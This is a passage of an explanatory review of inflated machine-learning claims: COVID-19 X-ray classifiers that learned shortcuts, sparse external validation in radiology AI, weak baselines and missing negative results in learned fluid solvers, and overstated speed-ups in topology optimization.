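DeGrave and colleagues found more direct evidence by editing the images. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap raised the network's odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the image without the disease and cut them by a factor of about 280 for the image with it. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds by more than the marker had, and none lowered them by more. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top edge, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised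 the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the networks used such features but not how much they did so on average.

Even the outside test may have overstated how well the networks detected COVID-19. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a network could score better by recognising men, and an outside test would not reveal it. DeGrave and colleagues measured a loss of half the networks' performance on the outside test, and inferred that shortcuts also explained part of the rest. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease.

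Studies that avoided merged public data give some idea of what an X-ray can show. Maguolo and Nanni describe an Italian team that collected its own images of 250 patients with COVID-19 and 250 without, and reached an AUC of 0.80 on a separate test set. A Spanish team reported 97 percent accuracy for severe cases, 88 percent for moderate ones and 66 percent for mild ones, but its network learned nothing useful about patients without symptoms. X-rays carry information about the disease, but less in the early cases that doctors most want to catch.

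Better datasets can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether a model could separate the two groups of patients by image sharpness or contrast alone. A model could do so in COVIDx, a popular merged dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### What the emergency excuses

The researchers who merged these collections had little else to use, because the disease was new and few hospitals had released scans. A working model might have helped where laboratory tests were scarce. James Rudd, a senior author of the Cambridge review, recalled "such a hunger for information" in the early days and said some publications were no doubt rushed. The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that clinical use of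 these models was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

This is a good defence of building the models but a weaker defence of the claims made for them. Even with few COVID-19 images, researchers did not have to compare adults with small children, because large collections of adult X-rays were public. Maguolo and Nanni published their warning in April 2020, and any team could easily have checked its own data by blacking out the lungs. The practice was not limited to the pandemic either. DeGrave and colleagues point to earlier work on tuberculosis and skin lesions in which the source of an image also correlated with the diagnosis.

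### Testing on outside data since then

The COVID-19 findings are more than five years old, but audits from 2025 and 2026 do not show that testing on outside data has become routine in medical imaging. *Radiology artificial intelligence* reviewed 535 studies from 2015 to 2019 and found that 31 percent had used external validation. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 268 studies published in five leading radiology journals in 2022 and found that 29.5 percent had done so. The share was 40.7 percent among the 113 deep-learning studies, so there may have been progress with those models.

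Rates of external validation vary widely across the reviews from 2026. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found it in 2 of 61 studies (3 percent), *Methodological quality of cardiac CT and MRI radiomics studies* in 21 of 154 (14 percent), *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* in 11 of 40 (28 percent), and *Artificial intelligence in spine care* in 53 percent.

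Two reviews of brain imaging found very different rates of external validation. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reports it in 69 of 91 studies, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* in only 40 of 213. Most of those 40 had only tested on another public benchmark, sometimes a different edition of the one used for training. The rates evidently depend on which papers reviewers include and what they count as external data, so a difference between two fields' rates is weak evidence of change over time.

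*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) screened papers on surgical data from a leading medical-imaging conference, 46 from 2023 and 89 from 2025, and found no systematic trend towards better validation. In radiomics, which predicts disease from measured features of a scan such as texture, quality scores have risen steadily, but the median across 1,574 publications was still only 31 percent of the maximum, according to *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*.

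When researchers test on external data, the drop is usually much smaller than the one DeGrave and colleagues found. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that reported results on both internal and external data. Only six met their criteria, and the median fall in AUC was about 0.03. A small median can still hide a serious failure. One model for detecting neck fractures still caught 86 percent of them in a group of older patients, but the share of patients without fractures it correctly cleared fell from 94 to 70 percent. Six studies are also a small and probably favourable sample, since researchers who expect a bad result have little reason to run the test.

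Outside researchers often cannot test COVID-19 detection models on their own scans. Lee and colleagues found that only 13 of 113 deep-learning studies had released a model that others could use.

Public evidence for commercial products is also incomplete. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, read the public summaries for 717 radiology devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by June 2024. They found clinical testing in 29 percent of the summaries and prospective testing, which follows patients forward from the start of a study, in 5 percent. The summaries can omit tests that a company carried out. A later census covered all AI devices authorised up to December 2025 and reported its result in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

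## Solving the equations of fluid flow: weak baselines and missing negative results

Unlike the COVID-19 researchers, researchers who study fluid flow rarely run short of data, because they can generate as many training and test cases as they like by running an established simulation program. The problem in this field is mostly weak baselines. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, the physicists Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim checked 76 articles that reported a learned solver beating a standard one, and judged that 60 of them had used a weak baseline.

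### How a solver trades accuracy for time

A partial differential equation relates how fast a quantity changes in time to how it varies from place to place. The Navier-Stokes equations, for example, describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid evolve. Most real flows have no known exact solution, so engineers use a solver, a program that computes an approximate one.

A simple solver divides space into a grid of cells and stores the state of the fluid in each cell. It uses the neighbouring cells to work out each cell's state a short time later, and repeats this step until it reaches the time of interest. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but take longer. In a two-dimensional flow, halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells, and the solver usually has to halve its time step to stay stable, so the run takes about eight times as long. Reducing the grid from 256 cells per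 side to 64 cuts the work by a factor of about 64 but increases the error.

Solvers also differ in how much accuracy they get from each cell. A finite-volume method stores an average value per cell, while a discontinuous Galerkin method stores a short polynomial. The polynomial can represent a curve inside the cell, so the method needs far fewer cells when the flow is smooth. A pseudo-spectral method describes the whole flow as a sum of waves, which works extremely well for smooth flows in a simple box. The best method for a given equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one.

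A learned solver is usually a surrogate model. Researchers run a standard solver on many cases, train a neural network to reproduce the results, and then use the network to produce new solutions in one pass or a few large steps. The speed-up they report is the standard solver's running time divided by the network's, and it normally leaves out the time needed to generate the data and train the network.

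### Two rules for a fair comparison

McGreivy and Hakim ask first that researchers compare two solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many teams instead time their network against the solver that generated its training data. That solver ran on a fine grid to give nearly exact answers, and the network is less accurate.

Suppose a standard solver takes 64 seconds on a fine grid and one second on a coarse grid, where its error is 2 percent. A network with the same 2 percent error takes half a second. It is 128 times faster than the fine run but only twice as fast as the coarse one. Comparing it with the fine run is misleading, because a user who can accept a 2 percent error doesn't need the fine run, and the standard solver itself runs 64 times faster on the coarse grid. The network's picture of the flow may look right, but that doesn't show an advantage over the coarse run, whose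 picture often looks right too.

Their other rule is to compare with an efficient numerical method. Which methods are efficient depends on the equation. For the Poisson equation, which many flow solvers use to find the pressure, the best choice for large problems is usually multigrid, a method that works on several grids of different coarseness. For small problems, solving the system of equations directly is faster.

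McGreivy and Hakim also recommend caution, beyond the two rules, when comparing a neural network with a general-purpose software package. Such packages give up speed to handle many kinds of problem, so a network trained for one narrow task can easily beat them on speed. Researchers should also explain their choice of hardware, because graphics processors (GPUs) speed up neural networks a great deal but some standard methods hardly at all.

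### Sixty weak baselines in 76 articles

In a search that ended on 1 April 2023, McGreivy and Hakim went through the publication lists of 258 researchers and the articles that cited two well-known papers, and picked 358 articles to examine closely. An article qualified if it used machine learning to compute an approximate solution to a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy such as the number of grid cells, with that of a standard numerical method. They excluded weather and climate models, simplified models of turbulence, and inverse problems, in which researchers infer unknown causes from measurements.

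Of the 82 qualifying articles, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two reported similar or mixed results. McGreivy and Hakim judged the main claim in each of the 76, normally the figure in the abstract, and rated 14 of these claims fair and two doubtful. When they could not tell whether an article had broken a rule, they assumed it had not.

Their notes on the individual articles show that 41 broke the rule on equal accuracy and 25 broke the rule on efficient methods, with six breaking both. The second rule calls for expert judgement about which method is best, and Hakim has published on the discontinuous Galerkin methods that the two often recommend. Outsiders can check breaches of equal accuracy much more easily. A reader who dismissed every verdict on efficiency would still find more than half of the 76 articles at fault.

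Among the 14 articles that made fair comparisons, the largest speed-up in a main claim was four- to fivefold. Some of the articles with weak baselines claimed speed-ups of ten thousand, a hundred thousand or even a million times.

### How a thousandfold speed-up became sevenfold

McGreivy and Hakim re-tested ten of the articles against stronger baselines. The most cited was by Li and colleagues, who introduced the Fourier neural operator. This network takes the state of a flow on a grid and predicts the flow at a later time. Each of its several layers splits its input into waves of different lengths, discards the short waves, multiplies the long ones by learned weights and converts the result back to a grid. The layer also applies a learned operation to its input at each grid point separately, adds the two results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function.

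Li and colleagues tested the network on a two-dimensional flow in a square where fluid leaving through one edge re-enters through the opposite edge. They generated the data with a pseudo-spectral solver on a grid of 256 by 256 points. On that grid, the solver took 2.2 seconds and the network took 0.005 seconds. The network was 440 times as fast, and the abstract described it as "up to three orders of magnitude faster" than traditional solvers.

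The baseline, a pseudo-spectral solver, is an efficient method and an excellent choice for this flow. But its output served as the exact answer, and the network's output differed from it, so the comparison was between running times at different levels of accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim found that another standard method, a discontinuous Galerkin solver, was about as accurate as the network on a grid of only seven by seven cells. With eight coefficients in each cell, it tracked 392 numbers instead of 65,536. The network was seven times faster than this baseline.

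Some of the remaining sevenfold lead may come from the difference in hardware. According to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Li and colleagues timed both methods on a GPU. But McGreivy and Hakim compared the network on a GPU with their own solver on a laptop CPU.

### How a 24-fold lead became a tenfold deficit

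DeepONet, by Lu and colleagues, combines two networks. One turns the input, such as the starting shape of a wave, into a list of weights. The other turns a point in space and time into a list of values, and the prediction at that point is the weighted sum of those values.

One of DeepONet's test problems was one-dimensional advection, in which a current carries a shape along a line. Lu and colleagues compared DeepONet with a finite-difference solver, which works with values at grid points, using 100 points in space and 100 in time. The solver took 0.009 seconds on one processor core, and DeepONet was 24 times faster. McGreivy and Hakim replaced this baseline with a standard discontinuous Galerkin solver that had 13 cells and a quadratic curve in each. It reached similar accuracy in 0.00006 seconds on a laptop, 150 times faster than the old baseline and about ten times faster than DeepONet.

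The tenfold figure is rough. If DeepONet's 24-fold lead is relative to the same 0.009 seconds, DeepONet took about 0.0004 seconds, and its deficit is closer to sixfold than tenfold. McGreivy and Hakim also used a similar but not identical starting shape and re-tested only one of the article's five fluid problems, but these caveats don't restore DeepONet's original lead.

### The other eight re-tests

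The table lists all ten results. Burgers' equation is a simplified, one-dimensional model of fluid flow.

| Learned solver | Test problem | Original claim | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | Two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Physics-informed neural operator | Two-dimensional flow, more viscous | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
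| Learned discretisation | Burgers' equation | 4 to 8 times coarser grid | 2 to 4 times fewer stored values |
| Google's accelerated flow solver | Two-dimensional flow | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Low-order solver with learned correction | Burgers' equation | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| DeepONet | One-dimensional advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
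| Physics-informed DeepONet | Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Neural Green's function | Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |
| Learned iterative solver | Poisson equation | 2 to 3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Message-passing solver | Burgers' and wave equations | Much faster | 1,000 times slower |

In seven of the ten cases, the stronger baseline beat the learned solver. Some of the weak baselines were honest mistakes. The paper on the learned iterative solver compared it at equal accuracy with multigrid from a general-purpose package, the fastest of the options tried. On a grid of 256 by 256 points, the package took almost 20 seconds. McGreivy and Hakim used a direct solver, which suits a grid of that size better than multigrid, and solved the same kind of problem in 12 milliseconds.

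The ten articles are not a random sample of the 76. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, which are quick to re-test and suit the best standard methods. The results show that prominent claims failed, but they don't establish that seven in ten would fail across all 76 articles. A learned solver might do better on a complicated three-dimensional flow, where the standard methods are slower.

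### How the developers replied

Before publishing, McGreivy and Hakim emailed the researchers behind every article. They received 15 replies about 23 articles. Seven agreed and suggested improvements, two supplied further information and six disagreed. In response, McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries in their list of articles and one of the ten re-tests.

The clearest confirmation came from the Google team, which re-tested its own claim. It had compared its solver at equal accuracy, but with a finite-volume method. It later found that a pseudo-spectral baseline, run on its own hardware, was much faster than the finite-volume method and also faster than a similar learned solver. In the first version of its follow-up paper, the team concluded that "there is little potential for accelerating 2D turbulence beyond traditional spectral solvers."

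Johannes Brandstetter, whose team built the message-passing solver, uploaded a revised version of the article describing it after corresponding with McGreivy and Hakim. In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), he acknowledged that learned solvers are hard to compare fairly with earlier methods and called for stronger benchmark problems.

Developers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) wrote that they were ashamed to have left a fair comparison out of their first submission on flow around aircraft wings. They then lowered the standard solver's accuracy to match their network's, and the network was still 9.5 times faster on an ordinary processor and roughly ten times faster again on a GPU. A learned solver can therefore still be faster at equal accuracy. However, the baseline was OpenFOAM, a general-purpose package that McGreivy and Hakim consider slow,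 so the speedup over the best available method may be smaller.

### Where the negative results went

Only four of the 82 articles in the audit reported that their learned solver did worse than the standard one. McGreivy and Hakim suspected that researchers were leaving out failures, so they checked the abstracts of 400 articles that cited the Google paper. Of the 232 abstracts that described clearly positive or negative results, 220 (95 percent) reported only positive results, 12 reported both, and none reported only negative results. Articles that cite a well-known success may report more positive results than the field as a whole, and researchers in every field put their best results in the abstract. Even so, McGreivy and Hakim describe the 95 percent share as unusually high compared with other sciences.

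Some abstracts left out unfavorable results. One described a learned scheme as similar to or better than a classical one, but the article's body and appendix showed that another version of the classical scheme beat the learned one on at least five of six test problems. Another abstract reported that a network reduced the number of solver iterations by about 25 percent. The article's first author told McGreivy and Hakim privately that the whole computation took significantly longer than the standard method.

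Other teams reported running times for only some equations, or highlighted only the equation on which their method did best. These are researcher degrees of freedom, choices that authors can make after seeing the results.

### A natural experiment with slower networks

To measure this selective reporting, McGreivy and Hakim needed articles by researchers who had an unfavourable result to report. They found them in research on physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs. A PINN needs no solved examples, because training adjusts the network until its output satisfies the equation. But researchers normally have to train it again for each new case, which usually takes hours to days, while a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes.

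McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver with 60 articles that used PINNs on fluid-related equations. If researchers reported good and bad results equally, both groups should mention relative speed about equally often. In the first group, 61 of the 76 abstracts (80 percent) compared the method's speed or computing requirements with those of a standard solver, while 5 of the 60 abstracts (8 percent) in the PINN group did. Only seven of the 60 PINN articles made the comparison anywhere in the text.

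In this experiment, McGreivy and Hakim assume that the PINN researchers knew their networks were slower than standard solvers. They did not ask the researchers, but they give three reasons for the assumption. First, it is common knowledge in the field that PINNs are slow. Second, for every article in the sample, the researchers checked accuracy against data they had generated with a standard solver, so they must have seen how long that solver took. Third, most of the articles were about making PINNs faster. McGreivy and Hakim had also excluded eight articles that claimed a PINN was faster than a standard solver, most of which ignored training time.

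The assumption is plausible, but the two groups are not quite comparable. The first group included only articles that compared speed with a standard method, so it is missing any article that had a good result but no such comparison. The PINN articles did not have to meet this condition. Of the seven that did make the comparison, five (71 percent) reported it in the abstract, close to the 80 percent in the first group. The contrast between 80 and 8 percent therefore overstates the effect of selective reporting by an unknown amount.

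More tellingly, 53 of 60 articles never mentioned how their method's speed compared with the standard one. Some researchers may have thought it unnecessary to repeat what everybody in the field knew, but newcomers would still get too favourable an impression of these methods.

McGreivy and Hakim write that they have evidence of reporting bias, not proof, and that other causes could have contributed. Their audit covers only fluid-related equations and the ordinary task of computing a solution from known conditions, so its findings may not apply to solid mechanics, quantum mechanics or inverse problems. They also estimate what the literature would look like with strong baselines and complete reporting, but warn readers not to treat the estimate as precise.

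McGreivy and Hakim attribute the weak baselines partly to a gap between machine learning and numerical analysis. Many machine-learning researchers know little about numerical methods, while numerical analysts tend to study the theory of their algorithms and seldom publish benchmarks that would help an outsider choose between them. Even specialists find it hard to predict which method will be fastest on a given problem. McGreivy and Hakim attribute the missing negative results to a reward system that favours positive findings and to well-meaning researchers who look for ways in which machine learning might help. Their proposed remedies include registered reports and challenge problems set by scientists in the field.

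### The choice of test problems can pick the winner

Researchers can also influence a comparison by choosing which problems to test on, even when every baseline is strong. Several groups have published benchmark suites, which are shared collections of equations, data and scores. *PDEBench*, for instance, offers a range of time-dependent problems for comparing new models with classical simulations and other learned models.

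Huang and colleagues reanalysed the published result tables of several benchmark suites to compare the Fourier neural operator with the U-Net, a network that repeatedly shrinks a grid to capture large patterns and then enlarges it to restore detail. The Fourier neural operator had the lower error on all eleven tasks in PDEBench, but on only 43 percent of the tasks in CFDBench, a suite of flow problems, and 20 percent of those in APEBench, which tests predictions over many time steps. A developer of either network could therefore choose a respected public suite and report a win.

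Rankings were also unstable within the suites. Huang and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how similar the rankings of methods were across the tasks in a suite. W is 1 when the order is the same on every task and close to 0 when the orders have nothing in common.

| Suite | Methods compared | Agreement between tasks (Kendall's W) | Share of tasks on which the Fourier neural operator beats the U-Net |
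|---|---|---|---|
| PDEBench | 3 | 1.00 | 100% |
| CFDBench | 7 | 0.32 | 43% |
| APEBench | 5 | 0.15 | 20% |
| PINNacle | 11 variants of PINNs | 0.10 | Not applicable |

The order of methods appears stable on PDEBench, but this is less surprising because its main table compares only three very different methods. On PINNacle, eight different variants each came first on at least one of 18 tasks. The suites differ in their equations, their scoring and how their makers trained each network, and the reanalysis cannot show which of these differences reversed the result. None of the suites combines strong classical baselines with tests on unfamiliar conditions.

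Huang and colleagues also checked whether two published accuracies would reproduce. They re-ran a network built around Green's functions, which describe how a system responds to a disturbance at a single point. With the original code, architecture and metric, the errors on every non-trivial case were 1.8 to 40 times larger than reported. In their own version of a Fourier neural operator study, the errors were 0.6 to 0.7 times those in the original article. Published accuracy in this field is evidently not always too optimistic, though two methods are too few to show a tendency.

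### Where learned solvers win and lose in 2026

The articles in the audit date from 2023 or earlier. In September 2026, Huang (a different Huang) and Stuart published a more careful comparison, *Cost-Accuracy Trade-Offs*. They used the same modified Fourier neural operator for all three problems and picked a suitable classical solver for each. Rather than report a single speed-up, they ran each solver at many settings and plotted its running time against its error. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce the data and train the models, which favours the learned solvers.

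On all three problems, the learned solver was faster than the classical solver at low to moderate accuracy but slower at high accuracy.

In the first problem, a fluid seeps through porous ground. The classical solver used multigrid on one CPU core. At comparable error, the network was slightly faster than this solver on a CPU and about ten times faster again on a GPU. The network did more arithmetic than multigrid, but of a kind that modern hardware executes very quickly.

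The network's error on this problem levelled off at about half a percent. Increasing the training set from 1,000 cases to 8,000 reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.49 percent, and enlarging the network as well reduced it only to 0.47 percent. A user of the classical solver can keep reducing the error by refining the grid, with a predictable increase in computation.

For two-dimensional flow, Huang and Stuart used a setting close to the one where Li and colleagues had claimed a thousandfold speedup. The network was about ten times faster than a pseudo-spectral solver on both CPUs and GPUs, because it replaces many small time steps with one large learned step. This is consistent with the sevenfold speedup in McGreivy and Hakim's re-test, and this time both methods ran on the same kind of hardware. But each prediction becomes the input to the next, so the network's errors accumulate. Training the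 network on several successive steps slowed this but did not stop it.

The third problem was predicting the air pressure on the surface of a car. The network predicted it directly from the car's shape, while the classical solver, OpenFOAM, had to compute the flow in all the surrounding space. The network's average error was between 12.0 and 13.5 percent. OpenFOAM reached an error of 12.1 percent in about 31 minutes on 256 processor cores. On a much coarser grid, it took nine minutes on four cores and had an error of 25.9 percent. The network was substantially faster at a comparable error.

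This third comparison is less exact than the other two because Huang and Stuart measured the network's error against simulations from a public dataset and OpenFOAM's error against their own finest runs. They chose OpenFOAM because the car industry uses it, so the result describes the gain over common practice, not necessarily over the most efficient method. The network's error was also much larger than average for a few cars, and the worst was a relatively tall vehicle with strong pressure changes over the bonnet. Such cases could mislead an engineer who uses the network to search for better designs.

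Other recent work also finds that the answer depends on how hard the problem is and how accurate the solution has to be. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026), which does count the data and training that learned solvers need, found that these solvers became more worthwhile as the simulations got harder. This supports the objection that small, simple problems put learned solvers at a disadvantage.

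*Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) compares learned solvers with a classical simulation on a coarse grid of 64 by 64 points. After 20 steps, the classical simulation had an error of 0.0048, while the best learned solver had an error of 0.030. After 80 steps, the errors were 0.010 and 0.316. These figures don't measure running time, but they show how accurate a deliberately coarse classical run can be, and why it belongs in the comparison.

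Some developers now routinely report speed at equal accuracy. *NPSolver* (2026) describes a network for the Poisson equation that takes 9 milliseconds to reach an error that an iterative numerical solver reaches in 152 milliseconds on an identical GPU. This satisfies McGreivy and Hakim's first rule. Whether the speedup of more than 15-fold would hold under their second rule depends on how efficient the iterative solver is. In both of McGreivy and Hakim's re-tests on the Poisson equation, a direct solver was at least 35 times faster than the learned method.

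## Designing structures: what remains of a speed-up when all costs are counted

McGreivy and Hakim's audit found weak baselines behind 79 percent of the favourable claims, but it covered only fluid-related equations. Researchers also report large speed-ups from using machine learning to design solid structures. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, re-ran the released code of eight such methods on one workstation. For one of the two methods they studied in depth, the published times imply a 134-fold speed-up, but the re-test found a speed-up of between 1.5-fold and 3.5-fold. Even that range excludes the time needed to produce the training data and train the model.

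### Placing material to make a structure stiff

Topology optimization is a method for working out where to put a limited amount of material so that a structure performs well. An engineer designing a bracket specifies the space it may fill, the points where bolts hold it, the loads it must carry and the amount of metal available. The aim is usually to make the bracket as stiff as possible. Engineers score a design by its compliance, which is the applied force multiplied by the movement it causes, so a lower compliance means a stiffer structure.

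The standard classical method, SIMP, divides the space into small elements and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It computes how the structure deforms under the loads, moves material to where it adds the most stiffness, and repeats. An element's stiffness is proportional to the cube of its density, so a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. This pushes elements towards being either solid or empty. Each round requires solving a large system of equations, and the engineer has to start again whenever the loads or supports change.

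A network trained on many finished designs might skip all these rounds. In *Optimize Any Topology*, Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 2.2 million optimized two-dimensional structures and trained a model called OAT on it. OAT is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a design remains. On a grid of 256 by 256 elements, OAT produced a design in 0.51 seconds, while the team's SIMP code took 68.3 seconds for 150 rounds.

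Some of OAT's designs are unusable as generated. On randomly generated problems, 39 percent had more than twice the compliance of the SIMP design, which Heyrani Nobari and colleagues counted as failure. A design can look almost identical to the SIMP one and still fail because a little material is missing at a load or support. Ten rounds of ordinary optimization cut the failure rate to 16 percent. On the 256 by 256 grid, these rounds raised the total time to 3.28 seconds, which reduces the speed-up from 134-fold to about 21-fold by the team's timings.

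### From 134-fold to 3.5-fold

Yang and Wang compared OAT with classical optimization in four ways, changing one thing at a time.

| Comparison on a 256 by 256 grid | OAT's speed-up | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Published times | 134 | |
| Both released codes on one workstation | 78.6 | Hardware and other running conditions |
| Efficient classical code, 150 rounds | 18.6 | The classical implementation |
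| Efficient classical code, stopped at OAT's design quality | 3.47 | The quality the classical code has to reach |

Moving both programs to one workstation mattered least. The released SIMP code took 37 seconds there and OAT about half a second.

For the next comparison, Yang and Wang replaced the classical code's solver for the deformation equations with an iterative multigrid method on a GPU. They kept the rest of the algorithm, including the rule for moving material and the 150 rounds. The run now took 8.8 seconds. The fall from 78.6 to 18.6 therefore reflects only a better implementation of the same algorithm. Every component of the faster code had been published before OAT, so OAT's developers could have used them.

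The last comparison measures how long the classical code takes to produce a design as good as OAT's. Yang and Wang ran the code from scratch with limits ranging from 5 to 150 rounds, scored every design with OAT's own evaluation program, and took the time of the shortest run that matched OAT's score. In one problem, 15 rounds were enough.

This procedure favours the classical code, because Yang and Wang picked the stopping point after seeing all the results. An engineer would not know in advance that 15 rounds were enough, and would have to spend time checking. Their timings excluded scoring the designs. They had also written their code for the GPU used in the test, while OAT ran one design at a time, without the batching and compilation that its own script applies. Leaving out OAT's repair rounds saved OAT time but made its designs easier to match.

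The 3.47 speed-up is also uncertain because it comes from five problems and depends on what counts as a match. Yang and Wang had planned to compare stiffness alone. By that rule, the classical code matched OAT on four of the five problems, and OAT was only 1.72 times faster. But the evaluation program rounds every element to solid or empty, which can add material and so make a design stiffer without better optimization. Yang and Wang added a limit on material after the runs to account for this. The classical code then matched OAT on only three problems, and OAT's speed-up rose to 3.47. On a larger set of 25 problems, the two rules gave speed-ups of 1.47 and 1.59. The stopping point favours the classical code, but 3.47 is still the highest of the four estimates.

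On a smaller grid of 64 by 64 elements, OAT was slower than the efficient GPU code on the five problems but 1.91 times faster than an efficient CPU solver. OAT may do better when a user generates several designs and keeps the best. When Yang and Wang kept the best of five designs on the larger grid, the classical code matched that design within 150 rounds on only 12 of 25 problems under the stricter rule. They did not time the evaluations needed to find the best design.

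*OAT3D* (Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built OAT, extends the method to three dimensions and reports results more fully than before. It gives two speed-ups, both measured on the same type of GPU. The model produced a raw design 44.9 times faster than classical optimization, but 42 percent of the raw designs failed. Generating two designs, keeping the better one and improving it for ten rounds took 15.0 seconds, against 54.9 seconds for the classical code, which already used multigrid on a GPU. That is a speed-up of 3.65. The improved designs were still slightly worse, with 2.7 percent more compliance on average than the classical ones, not counting the 6 percent that failed. The classical code ran until its design had almost stopped changing, so it might have reached that slightly lower quality sooner.

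### Seven other methods

The other method that Yang and Wang studied in depth, HGTO, needs no training data. It represents a design with a neural network and adjusts the network separately for each problem. On their workstation, HGTO was 4.9 and 10.8 times faster than its developers' classical code on the two largest grids, close to the published figures. Yang and Wang then ran the same classical algorithm on the GPU with a faster equation solver. This version reached the stiffness of HGTO's designs in less time than HGTO did in all six two-dimensional problems they tried.

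The remaining six methods came from a random sample of articles. Yang and Wang tried every speed claim in the sample that had public code. They dropped a seventh method before timing it because their version of its classical code reproduced only 57 of 100 stored results to within 1 percent, short of the 95 they had required.

| Method | Published speed-up | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| HGTO | 4.2 and 9.6 | Took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as the classical code |
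| Network that estimates heat conduction | 2,280 to 24,747 | 3.6 times faster |
| VoroTO, for structures with a fine cellular pattern | 20,775 | Took 4.7 times as long as the classical code |
| Generator that returns a design in one pass | About 10,000 | 16,000 to 17,000 times faster |
| Network that predicts some of the optimization steps | 1.16 | 1.145 times faster |
| Network that turns a coarse design into a fine one | 5 to 10 | Not comparable |
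| Network for the repeating cell of a three-dimensional material | 2,400 | Not comparable |

The heat-conduction network lost most of its speed advantage in two stages. On Yang and Wang's machine, the classical solver from the network's article ran 12 to 38 times faster than the article's table indicated, which reduced the speed-up to between 320 and 1,112. Comparing the network with a direct solver for the same equations, which was more accurate than the network, reduced the speed-up to 3.6. VoroTO's developers had projected the classical running time instead of measuring it. The re-test covers only this claim and only stiffness, so VoroTO may have other benefits.

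The network that predicts optimization steps kept its small advantage over a baseline that already used a fast solver. The one-pass generator's much larger advantage is less convincing. After Yang and Wang retrained it from the released code, its designs had almost twice the compliance that the classical method eventually reached. They timed the classical code only until it matched those poor designs, but that code was slow and needed more than 4,600 analyses of the structure. They kept each article's classical algorithm, so they could not tell whether a better one would close the gap.

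Two methods had no result because one article's main baseline was not public and the other article's researchers had not released a trained model.

### An audit that depends on the judge

Yang and Wang also wanted to know how often articles in this field compare designs of unequal quality. They searched for studies that compared machine learning with classical methods in structural or thermal design and drew 200 at random from 655 eligible records. Ninety were behind paywalls and 27 had no readable text. After further exclusions, 57 articles remained, and 28 of them made a claim about speed or cost. The median claimed speed-up was 24.5, and the largest was 300,000.

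Anthropic's Claude models did most of the judging. Two of them read each article separately and applied rules adapted from McGreivy and Hakim's, and a Claude model settled their disagreements. It concluded that 8 of the 28 speed claims did not compare designs of matching quality. Seven of the eight compared a network with a full classical run although the network's designs were measurably worse. One of these articles implied a speed-up of 3,913 times, but the network's designs had an average compliance 4.2 percent too high. That average excluded the 4.1 percent of designs that came out in disconnected pieces.

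Yang and Wang then reviewed the models' verdicts and counted 11. In two of the three additional articles, the researchers had checked only how closely the designs resembled the classical ones, not how stiff they were. Yang and Wang's review was not an independent check, since they could see the models' verdicts. They had planned for people to verify the coding but replaced that step with the language models.

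The two Claude models gave the same answer on the quality rule for only 55 percent of the articles, not far above chance. When Yang and Wang gave the task to two OpenAI models, one found unmatched quality in 21 of 32 speed claims and the other in 14 of 38. The totals differ because the models also differed on which articles made a speed claim. Unequal comparisons evidently occur in this field, but the audit can't establish how often.

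It is even less informative about inefficient baselines. No article failed the rule against them, but failing required positive evidence of inefficiency, and an article that did not name its equation solver passed. Only one of the 28 articles named its solver. The result therefore does not contradict the high rate of weak baselines in fluid research, where McGreivy and Hakim could also fail an article for using an inefficient type of method.

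### How many queries repay the training

A user who has to create the model recovers some of the time spent on its data and training with each new case the model solves.

Let D be the cost of generating the data, T the cost of training, c the cost of one classical solve at the surrogate model's accuracy and s the cost of one query to the surrogate. After N queries, the classical method has cost N × c and the surrogate D + T + N × s. The two are equal when

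N = (D + T) / (c − s).

This is the break-even number. If the surrogate is no faster than the classical solve, it never breaks even.

Suppose a classical solve takes 10 seconds and a surrogate query takes 1 second. The developers spend 10,000 seconds solving 1,000 cases for training data and 8,000 seconds training the surrogate. Each query saves 9 seconds, so the surrogate breaks even after 18,000 / 9 = 2,000 queries. If a query took only 0.1 seconds, the speed-up would rise from 10 to 100, but the break-even number would fall only to about 1,818. A better baseline matters far more, because if a coarser classical run reaches the surrogate's accuracy in 2 seconds, each 1-second query saves only 1 second and the break-even number rises to 18,000.

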